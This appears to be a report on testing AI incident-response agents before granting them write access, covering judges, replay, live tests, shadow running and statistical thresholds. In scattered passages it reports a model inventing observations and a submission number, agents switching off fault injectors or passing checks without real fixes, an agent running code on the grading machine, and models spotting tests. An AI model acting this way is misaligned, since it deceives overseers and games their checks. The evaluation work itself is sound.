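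Some claims have no observations behind them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions required the agent to call a verification tool that was not available. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls and reported invented stocks of bottled water and medical kits, along with the number of a submission that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong tool and reported a fact that this tool could not have shown. A reviewer would have to read the tool's output to catch this error, because the list of tool calls would look normal.

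The tool record can't show whether the agent used an observation. Run 1 checked the database's status, but the model might have proposed the same repair whatever the result was. An operator can test this by replacing the saved result with "accepts writes" and running the agent again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the status check had little effect on it.

### How accurate LLM judges are

An operator with thousands of trajectories can't have engineers read them all, so it may use an LLM judge. Riddell and colleagues gave their judge definitions and examples of the 16 failures, steps to follow and a fixed form for its verdicts, which had to cite evidence from the run. They chose GPT-5 because judges may favour their own output and it was not one of the models under test.

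To see whether a judge is accurate, people grade a sample of the same runs. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading when most runs are fine, because a judge that approved every run would also match most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose engineers find an unsupported diagnosis in 50 of 1,000 runs. The judge flags 45 of those and 95 of the 950 good runs, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. The judge and the engineers agree on 90% of runs, but chance alone would give about 82%, so kappa is only 0.43.

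Riddell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 after two of the authors reviewed 30 graded runs. This is very high, but the paper does not make clear whether it measures the authors' agreement with the judge or with each other. Thirty runs are also too few to show how well a judge recognises a failure that occurs in one run out of 50.

Two automatic graders can disagree widely on the same text. Young used two methods to check whether the reasoning in 10,276 cases acknowledged the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the cases as acknowledging it. The other method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to three LLM judges, classified 82.6% that way. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under one method and first under the other.

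Much of the disagreement arises because the phrase search accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. No human graded a sample, so it is unclear which result is closer to the truth. The three judges also received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, roughly 1,000 tokens, although the typical length varied by model and reached 3,818 tokens. An operator who shortens long trajectories to fit a judge's input could also cut out the decisive step.

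A judge can make the same mistakes as the agent, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice answers. If both infer from failed writes that the database is read-only, the judge will approve run 4's diagnosis. Cloud-OpsBench and SafeActBench avoid this by having a program check the tool record, but people must first write down the required evidence. An operator can do the same for the most important facts, such as whether the agent checked the status of the exact database it proposes to change. Once engineers have compared the judge's verdicts with their own on a sample of the company's incidents, the judge can look for problems that take reading to find, such as an agent ignoring contrary evidence.

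## Testing an agent before it can change anything

An operator can learn a good deal about an agent before giving it any access to the live system. The usual first test is *replay*, in which the agent investigates recorded evidence from a past or staged incident. Next comes a live test system, a running copy of an application that engineers break on purpose and the agent may repair. The last is *shadow running*, in which the agent works on real incidents as they happen, but software records its proposals without carrying them out.

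| Test | Same evidence in every run? | Does the agent's repair take effect? | Is the cause known beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Yes | No | Yes, if the records are right |
| Live test system | Roughly | Yes | Yes, because engineers caused the fault |
| Shadow running | No | No | No |

### Replaying recorded incidents

The operator would turn the online shop's outage into a replay test by saving the logs, error rates, dependency map and database status from that day. Software would then answer the agent's tool calls from these records, as in Cloud-OpsBench. If the agent passes with one prompt and fails with another, the cause must be the prompt or chance, and repeated runs can separate the two.

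A replay has to end with the agent's proposal because the saved responses can't reflect changes the agent makes. If the agent restored write mode and checked the database again, the replay would still return "read-only". A replay is also limited to the responses somebody saved. A recording of run 4 contains only two log searches, so an agent that requested the database's status would get no answer and might score worse than one that never requested it.

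iLert, a German company that sells incident-response software, uses both live tests and replay. Its chief executive explains in Software Engineering Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that the company first broke things in its own staging environment, a non-production copy of its system, and had the agent look for the cause. Copying that environment for large numbers of tests would cost too much, so iLert now also records real investigations, including every tool call and its result. After changing the model or prompt, it reruns a recorded investigation and compares the new report with the old one.

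iLert has tried two ways of comparing them. One uses an LLM judge. The other converts each report into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the two vectors are. The vector method is much cheaper, but "the order database is read-only" and "the order database is not read-only" would probably get similar vectors. With either method, somebody also has to check the old report, or the test will reward the agent for repeating an old mistake. Yildiz says that customers rarely rate a diagnosis even when the software asks them to.

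Datadog, which sells monitoring software, started using replay after a change that seemed to improve its agent made it worse. According to Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, engineers had started giving the agent the name of the service in the alert. This helped in a handful of test cases but brought irrelevant data into other investigations. The company noticed only when the agent began to miss causes across many internal incidents. Testing each tool separately had not helped, because the agent could get valid results from several tools and still combine them wrongly. Rerunning live investigations had not worked either, because the systems kept changing and the monitoring data expired.

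Datadog now runs its full set of test incidents every week and compares the results by technology and type of problem, so a gain on one kind of fault can't hide a loss on another. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the team found within days which kinds of investigation it improved and which it made worse.

One of the measures Datadog tracks is pass@k, which counts an incident as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts. This is useful to developers who want to know whether the agent can solve a problem at all, but it is the wrong measure for deciding whether to give the agent write access. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass 97% of the time with five attempts, but it would get all five right only 3% of the time.

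### Google's evaluation pipeline

Google builds its tests from records of how its engineers handled past incidents. These records are scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. A system called IRM-Analyzer uses AI to assemble them into a timeline of what the engineers did, which tools they used and which hypotheses they considered. Google can then compare the agent's investigation with the engineers'.

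Each incident also needs a *label*, the answer against which the agent is graded. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades:

- Software assigns *bronze* labels by rules of thumb.
- Software also assigns *silver* labels, but Google calibrates its confidence in them against gold labels and sets a minimum quality.
- Human experts verify *gold* labels, which the company also calls *golden data*.

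Google gets many of its gold labels from engineers on duty. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which specific changes ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This takes little time, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is plausible and wrong. An operator who copies this method could ask other engineers to label a sample without seeing the suggestions.

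Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to help decide whether to release a new version. An LLM judge compares the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the golden record. Conventional software grades the proposed repair, which must match the gold label exactly, including the *binary* (the compiled program) and its version. "Roll back the order service" would fail because it names neither, and a command needs both. After a failure, the judge can write a critique and file a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

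Recent incidents keep the test relevant as Google's systems change. But the score may fall from one night to the next because the new incidents are harder, so comparing the old and new versions of an agent requires running both on the same incidents.

Google measures an agent's *precision*, the share of its proposed repairs that are right, and its *recall*, the share of required repairs that it proposes correctly. If 1,000 incidents each need one repair and an agent proposes 600 repairs, 570 of them right, its precision is 95% and its recall is 57%. Precision matters more for write access, because an engineer can take over the incidents for which the agent proposes nothing.

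### How wrong labels distort precision

Suppose an agent proposes one repair for each of 1,000 incidents and 900 of the repairs are correct, so its true precision is 90%. The operator grades it with bronze labels, 100 of which are wrong.

If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling errors, about 90 of the 900 correct repairs are checked against a wrong label and marked wrong. If none of the agent's wrong repairs matches a wrong label, only 810 repairs are marked right, and the agent's observed precision is 81%.

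The agent and the labelling software might instead make the same mistakes. If both wrongly identify the service named in the alert as the cause in the same 100 incidents, every proposal matches its label and the observed precision is 100%, even though the agent is wrong in one incident out of ten.

Google uses gold labels to correct for this gap between observed and true precision. Its experts review a *stratified sample*, which takes incidents from each of several groups so that the sample is varied. An operator could apply the idea by having experts check 100 of the 810 proposals marked right and 100 of the 190 marked wrong. If they found that all of the first 100 and 47 of the second were right, the estimate would be

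0.81 × 1.00 + 0.19 × 0.47 ≈ 0.90

In the example with shared mistakes, the experts would find about ten wrong repairs in every 100 they checked. They would miss these mistakes if they checked only the proposals marked wrong, because no proposals would be marked wrong.

Shared mistakes are a particular risk at Datadog, whose agent helps to write the labels it is later tested against. The agent takes customers' feedback on an investigation, gathers related data and drafts the root cause, which engineers then review. Barton reports that this cut the time to validate a label by more than 95% in one week. The company compared the drafts with human judgements, and it sends drafts with low confidence scores to a person. A wrong draft with a high confidence score could still get through, and the agent would later score well for making the same mistake.

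### Live test systems

A live test system runs real software with simulated customers, so the agent's repair has real consequences. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the same injected fault can vary in severity, duration and reach. If the shop's database became read-only during heavy traffic, failed payments might pile up and slow other services, while the same fault in a quiet minute might affect only a few orders. Averaging over repeated runs evens out such differences.

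*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should use live systems because engineers in production have to cope with partial information and changing conditions. It objects that a saved snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. That objection is too harsh on snapshots that let the agent choose its own tools, but no snapshot can show whether a repair worked. An operator can compare versions of an agent by replaying snapshots, then test their repairs on a live system.

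A live test also needs a good definition of "repaired". AIOpsLab, an early benchmark of this kind, counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench does so if the alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues report that a script that keeps restarting programs can pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In both benchmarks, the agent can also find and switch off the software that injects the fault. SREGym hides that software and checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy.

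*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. After the agent declares it has finished, customer traffic continues for three minutes while a program measures errors and delays. The program then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that no protected data has changed and that the agent altered only permitted settings.

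### Results on live repair

SREGym has 90 problems, and Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every one. Without background disturbances, repair rates ranged from 40.4% for the research agent Stratus with Kimi K2.5 to 78.5% for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stratus with Sonnet had a repair rate of 83.3% on the 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but 59.0% on 13 new problems, which included disk errors and several faults at once. Stratus and Claude Code each ran three times on a disk-error problem, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run.

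After a wrong diagnosis, agents still made a successful repair in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some applied a familiar remedy for the symptom, and others tried something else when the failure persisted. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. In production, each failed attempt would have been another change to an already broken system.

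Incident-Arena tests newer models on 20 tasks in three applications. Each model attempted every task three times at each of its reasoning settings, for 3,000 runs in all.

| Model | Runs that passed | Average model cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | $2.51 |
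| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | $1.49 |

GPT-6 Astra did best at its second-highest setting, with about 65%. That figure comes from 60 runs, and Fu and colleagues warn that three attempts per task are too few to separate the leading models. An average also doesn't show whether a model passes the same tasks every time.

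In about two thirds of the failed runs, the agent did not carry out every step of the reference solution. It carried out every step in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those passed. In 340 of the rest, the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, often because the fault had left behind a backlog or damaged records. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, for example because it went back and changed a setting it had already corrected. A replay that compared the agent's steps with the reference solution would probably have passed the 340 runs in which the agent stopped too soon.

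Real incidents can also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, so around six were active at any time. It tested nine methods that used Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that used fixed rules without a language model. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100 for connecting alerts to faults, locating the causes and repairing them, and the fixed rules came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active.

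Some agents left customers worse off than if nobody had acted. With one method running on Kimi K2.5, customers had one and a half times as many failed or slow requests as they did with no intervention. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method did slightly better than no intervention. These comparisons rest on one run per application, and the team repeated the test with other fault schedules for only one agent. The test was also much harder than an ordinary hour on duty, because each fault lasted four to twelve minutes and the agent started a new round of work at most once every two minutes.

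In DBA-Bench, a test of database faults, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. This is the only human comparison that Fu and colleagues cite, so people might also fail many of the other tests.

### Shadow running

Shadow running tests an agent on the company's own systems, with real traffic and incidents that nobody selected. It can reveal that an important data source is missing, that the agent is too slow, or that it proposes repairs for alerts that would have cleared by themselves. It doesn't show how the agent would react if its first repair failed, because an engineer makes the repair instead.

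The engineer's work can also spoil the test. Once someone writes "looks like the order database" in the incident notes, an agent that reads the notes can copy the diagnosis. The operator should count only proposals made before the engineer found the cause, and the engineer should not see the agent's proposal while working.

Scoring is hard when the agent and the engineer choose different repairs. Suppose the shop's engineer switches to a standby copy of the database, while the agent proposes restoring write mode. Either repair would end the outage, but exact-match grading would mark the agent wrong. A match doesn't prove that the agent was right either, because the engineer's repair may have failed or the problem may have gone away on its own.

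Published studies of shadow running for infrastructure agents are scarce, but *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan et al., 2026) addresses the same scoring problem with staged faults. It lists valid and invalid repairs for each of 302 incidents and counts a proposal as valid if its operation, target and any necessary details fit the incident. The strongest methods named the faulty service in at least 91% of incidents, but at most 60% of their repairs were valid. One typical mistake was to restart a service that could not look up another service's address, when the fault was in the lookup.

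Qi and colleagues also carried out repairs on a live system. For one method, 146 of the 302 proposed repairs were on the list of valid repairs and restored the service. If the list left out a repair that would have worked, that repair would count as a failure.

An operator can combine these ideas for shadow running:

1. If the agent proposed the same repair as the engineer and it ended the incident, count the proposal as right.
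2. If the repairs differ, have an engineer who did not work on the incident judge both against conditions written in advance, without knowing which one the agent proposed.
3. If the reviewer can't decide, recreate the fault in a test system and carry out the agent's repair there.
4. If that is impossible, record the proposal as unresolved.

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 70 match a successful human repair, 12 are acceptable alternatives, 8 are wrong and 10 are unresolved. The agent was right between 82% and 92% of the time, depending on how many of the unresolved proposals were right. Counting only matches would give 70%, which is too low. Dropping the unresolved cases would give 91%, which is probably too high because unusual repairs are the hardest to judge.

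### What test incidents leave out

A model may have read about a test incident during training, because many benchmarks use public demonstration applications and publish the code that breaks them. Fu and colleagues inject new faults and block the agent's access to sites that host code. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, keeps 19 of its 59 tasks private. It is a successor to ITBench that uses recorded evidence and tests only diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% over three attempts per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 46%.

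A company's private incidents are less likely to be in a model's training data, but the agent can still find the answer in its own memory. Google's agent draws on examples of past investigations, and iLert's keeps long-term notes. If the shop's engineers wrote up the database outage afterwards, an agent that can search their reports will find the answer during a replay. The operator has to hide everything written after the incident began from the agent.

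Test incidents can also contain too little irrelevant data. Datadog at first saved only the data connected with the cause, and its agent did better in tests than in real investigations. The company then added data from related components that were not involved in the failure. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, and the number of usable test incidents fell by 35% because much of the older data had expired. Barton says that the results then predicted behaviour in production, but gives no figures.

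SREGym tests the same problem by adding brief, harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Every agent's diagnoses got worse. Claude Code's success rate fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, although its repair rate hardly changed. Agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they noticed, and some found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit.

Rare faults are a harder problem, since a company can't replay an incident it has never had. A set of recent incidents will mostly contain common faults, and an agent can score 95% on it without being tested on a failing disk. Engineers can stage some rare faults in a live test system and keep old, unusual incidents in a permanent test set. They should also report results for each kind of fault, even though some kinds will have very few runs.

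Benchmarks also often lack incidents in which the agent should change nothing. Fu and colleagues compared seven live benchmarks, including their own, and found such incidents only in AIOpsLab. An agent could therefore do well on the other six and still restore write access to a database that an engineer had deliberately made read-only. The operator can test for this by making a test database read-only, noting the reason in the maintenance schedule and giving the agent access to the schedule.

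Models may behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Fu and colleagues cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish tests from real use, so they removed obvious clues from their instructions. Agents can also exploit the test system. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own code on the grading machine. An operator should keep the grading software out of the agent's reach and read some of the successful trajectories as well as the failures.

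## How much successful testing justifies write access

Suppose the online shop's agent has worked through 300 past incidents and proposed the right repair every time. A clean record puts an upper limit on how often the agent would make a wrong change if it could act alone, but that limit can be higher than people expect.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, as a stricter counterpart to pass@k, which needs only one success. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

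pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs (pass@8), but has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). Pass^8 is the relevant measure for write access, because good repairs don't undo a bad one. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, adopts pass^k because repeated attempts are impractical in that work. But by default it reports the measure for k = 1, which is the ordinary success rate.

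To estimate pass^k from a test, the operator takes every possible group of k runs and calculates the share in which all k succeeded. Four of the shop's five runs succeeded, so six of the ten pairs contain only successes and the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.64, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The test system also has to return to the same state before each run, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Otherwise, a repair from the first run could make the second one easier.

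pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task, while production brings a different incident each time. Suppose an agent always repairs nine of ten equally common kinds of fault and never repairs the tenth. Its average pass^8 is 90%, because it never varies on any one fault. But its chance of getting eight new incidents right in a row is still 43%, since each has a one in ten chance of being the kind it can't repair. To estimate the chance of a week without mistakes, the operator needs the average success rate on new incidents and the number of incidents in a week.

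### What a clean record shows

Let p now be the chance that the agent makes a wrong change in an incident. The chance of n independent incidents without a wrong change is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, the operator sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 clean incidents, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time.

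At 10,000 actions a year, a 1% failure rate means 100 wrong actions. The agent may well do better, but 300 clean incidents can't rule out that rate. The operator needs about 30,000 clean trials to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, or at most one wrong action a year.

Even a good agent can fail such a test. One that is wrong once in 1,000 incidents has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300. If the operator planned for 300 incidents and saw one mistake, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

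The operator also has to count only the incidents in which the agent proposed a change. If the agent hands 100 of the 300 incidents to an engineer, those 100 provide no evidence about whether its changes would be right. The bound on the error rate of its proposed changes comes from the other 200 incidents and is 1.5%.

### Comparison with safety standards

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one range of permitted dangerous failure rates per demand, for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another per hour, for functions that act more often or continuously. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the top of each range.

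| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 300 million |

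The shop's 300 clean incidents would barely reach the SIL 2 band for rare demands. But an agent that acts 10,000 times a year is closer to a function in frequent or continuous demand, for which even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The agent would have to be wrong less than once in 114,000 actions, and the operator would need about 340,000 clean trials to show it.

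These figures are only a point of comparison. The standard covers harm to people, which a needless restart of a shop's web server does not cause. It also prescribes how engineers must develop and check a system, so passing tests is not enough to qualify a system for a level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4 but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

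### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued at NASA in 1993 that testing software for very high reliability takes too long to be feasible. They took a requirement typical of aircraft, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

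Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published failure data for six programs. In one of them, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Voting among several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a shared failure that occurs once in 10 million hours.

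Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore expect a 50% chance that the program will last as long again. If we count incidents instead of hours, the shop's agent has a 50% chance of handling the next 300 without a mistake and a 3% chance of handling the next 10,000 without one.

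An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered one such reason, the track record of the development method. If ten earlier products built with the same method all met their targets, their formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of meeting its target. That is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a million.

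Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the replies of the previous two decades. Some practitioners rejected failure probabilities for design faults because nobody can measure them and the numbers make it easy to deceive oneself. Others accepted that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and concluded that regulators were right to certify aircraft software based on good practice, without a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini asked both groups how anyone could know which practices work without estimating how often the resulting systems fail. This is a good answer, but it doesn't make the estimates easier to obtain.

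They also conceded that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that grades the answers are correct. They denied setting a universal limit, although other writers often credit them with one of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. A short program, for example, might contain no faults at all, and evidence of that should count. Such evidence is hardly available for an agent, because nobody can yet prove that a language model will never choose the wrong repair.

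Butler and Finelli allowed one exception that does help operators of agents. If a system receives few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly, they can measure even extremely low failure rates. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing against the aircraft requirement would take 16 days. An incident agent also has few inputs, and an operator can replay many incidents at once. At the $3.28 per run that GPT-6 Astra cost in Incident-Arena, 30,000 runs would cost about $98,000, which a large company could afford. Finding 30,000 different incidents with verified correct repairs would be much harder.

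An operator may be able to collect enough incidents to test for a failure rate of one in 100 or one in 1,000. The arguments from 1993 therefore rule out relying on tests alone for an action that must almost never go wrong, but they don't rule out write access in general.

### Repeated runs of one incident

Ten runs of the same incident aren't independent trials, because they share whatever makes that incident easy or hard. An operator with only 30 incidents who runs the agent ten times on each without a failure therefore can't use n = 300 in the 3/n bound. The results only show that the share of incidents the agent always gets wrong is below about 10%.

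Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error in an average success rate. If an operator tests M incidents with N runs each, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(MN)

Here ρ is the agent's chance of success on an incident and τ² is the variance of ρ between incidents. More runs per incident shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

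If an operator can do only 300 runs, one run on each of 300 incidents gives the best estimate of the agent's average success rate. Repeated runs of the same incident are still needed to measure how consistent the outcomes are. Separate alerts can also count as one incident. If a single network failure sets off 40 alerts and the agent handles them all correctly, the operator learns little more than from one alert.

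*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) mentions a shared prompt template and cache contents as other conditions that can link runs. It proposes comparing the scores from repeated runs with those that independent runs would produce. A large gap is a reason to inspect the runs before counting them separately.

### Changing faults and changing models

The bound applies only to incidents like those in the test. Suppose 30 of the shop's 300 test incidents involve databases, and the agent is wrong in 5% of database incidents and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the bound, and it has a 21% chance of passing all 300. If the shop then moves to a new database system and database incidents rise to 40% of the total, the agent's failure rate becomes 2%, twice the bound. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one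 environment into its reliability in another.

A new model version raises the same problem, because it may fail where the old one succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, each task was run 20 times, and a run with any incorrect side effect counted as a failure. Average success rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support, but the observed success rate rose on only 291 tasks and fell on 126. Some of the falls must be chance, since 20 runs give only a rough estimate for a single task, but an operator who looked only at the averages would have missed any real losses.

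An operator that needs three years to collect 30,000 live incidents will probably have changed its model before it finishes. It can rerun saved incidents on the new version, but it can't repeat months of shadow running.

If the agent fails on one of the 300 test incidents and an engineer rewrites the prompt until it passes, the 300 incidents no longer provide independent evidence, because the engineer has fitted the prompt to them. Littlewood and Strigini described a related problem in ordinary software, where a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The operator should withhold some incidents from the engineers and use them only to test the finished version.

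### Separate thresholds for each type of action

A success rate counts all failures equally. An agent that needlessly restarts a web server in 2% of incidents has a lower success rate than one that deletes the order database in 0.1%, but an online shop would much rather have the first agent.

Rabanser and colleagues score violations by severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Under these weights, four minor violations count as much as one severe one, which would be far too lenient towards the deletion of a database. The operator can do better by estimating the cost of each kind of mistake and working out how often it can afford one:

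highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable yearly loss / (actions per year × cost of a wrong action)

Suppose the shop's operator accepts an expected loss of $10,000 a year from each type of action, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a year in all.

| Action | Actions per year | Cost if wrong | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time to see that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
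| Restart one web server | 8,000 | $50 | 2.5% | 120 | 5 days |
| Roll back a release | 1,600 | $2,500 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 9 months |
| Restore write mode on a database | 400 | $50,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 15 years |

The operator could let the agent restart web servers after about a week of clean shadow running, if the week's incidents were varied enough. Allowing it to perform rollbacks would require most of a year of clean shadow running. An engineer would have to keep handling database repairs unless limits enforced at execution reduced the cost of a wrong repair. Six hundred clean trials would be enough if such a limit cut that cost to $5,000.

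A single threshold for all actions would work badly here. If the operator demanded the strictest failure rate, 0.05%, for the agent as a whole, the agent would need 6,000 clean trials. In the usual mix, only 240 of them would be database repairs, so the failure rate for repairs could still be over 1%.

Testing each action separately gives an agent more chances to pass a test by luck. An agent that is slightly too unreliable at all three actions has up to a 14% chance of passing at least one test, and the chance grows with the number of actions. An operator with dozens of action types could require 99% confidence on each, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.6/n.

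Expected loss is also too simple a measure for a mistake that could close the company or injure someone, because even a low yearly average doesn't make such a loss acceptable. And the risk of an action can change by the hour. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that moving traffic away from a site may carry little risk on a normal day but high risk during a regional peak.

The operator could instead compare the agent with the engineers who now do the work. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, because surgeons make mistakes too. If the shop's engineers choose the wrong release in 2% of rollbacks, 150 clean trials would suggest that the agent is no worse. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in the table, but someone must measure the engineers' error rate on comparable incidents, and the standard doesn't account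 for how much faster an agent can repeat a mistake.

### Thresholds in practice

Google's published criterion for write access has no numerical threshold. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that an agent may act alone in a specific, limited scenario only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against golden data. This wording does not specify what success rate the agent must significantly exceed. An agent that is right in 60 of 100 incidents does significantly better than one that is right half the time, but nobody would let it act alone for that reason.

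Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must meet before it goes into production, with stricter minimums for agents that act without review, but they don't propose values. They say an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable for autonomous use if its failures are unpredictable.

No single number would suit every operator, because the stakes differ, but any operator can state what its own evidence supports. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for such explicit claims, on the grounds that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The shop's claim might read: "With 95% confidence, this version of the agent chooses the wrong rollback in fewer than 1 in 400 cases, based on 1,200 separate incidents from the past year." An engineer can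 tell from this which permission the claim supports and which changes would make it outdated.

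## Granting write access by degrees

The online shop's operator can give an agent different levels of write access for different tasks. It could let the agent restart web servers without approval, require an engineer's approval for rollbacks and leave database repairs to people. Google grants permission in roughly this way, with five levels of autonomy and separate software that enforces them.

### Google's five autonomy levels

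An *autonomy level* says which tasks an agent does and which a human does. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the levels and what has to be in place before an agent moves up:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Manages repairs in several steps | Needed to reach this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 (manual) | Human | Human | Human | Human | – |
| L1 (assisted) | Software | Human | Human | Human | Tools that investigate, and engineers who use them |
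| L2 (partial) | Software | Human | Software | Human | More confidence in the proposed repairs, and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3 (high) | Software | Software | Software | Human | High precision in well-defined scenarios, and strong safety controls |
| L4 (full) | Software | Software | Software | Software | Ability to handle complex, changing incidents from start to finish |

Google considers the step from L2 to L3 critical because at L3 the system makes changes that no engineer has approved. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say where the line between minor and critical lies. If an L3 action fails a safety check, the system falls back to L2.

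AI Operator already does part of what defines L4, since it investigates again and plans another repair if the alert hasn't cleared. Retrying is risky after a wrong diagnosis, and one agent in SREGym averaged nearly four repair attempts in such cases. An infrastructure operator could let an agent make one change per incident without approval and require approval after that.

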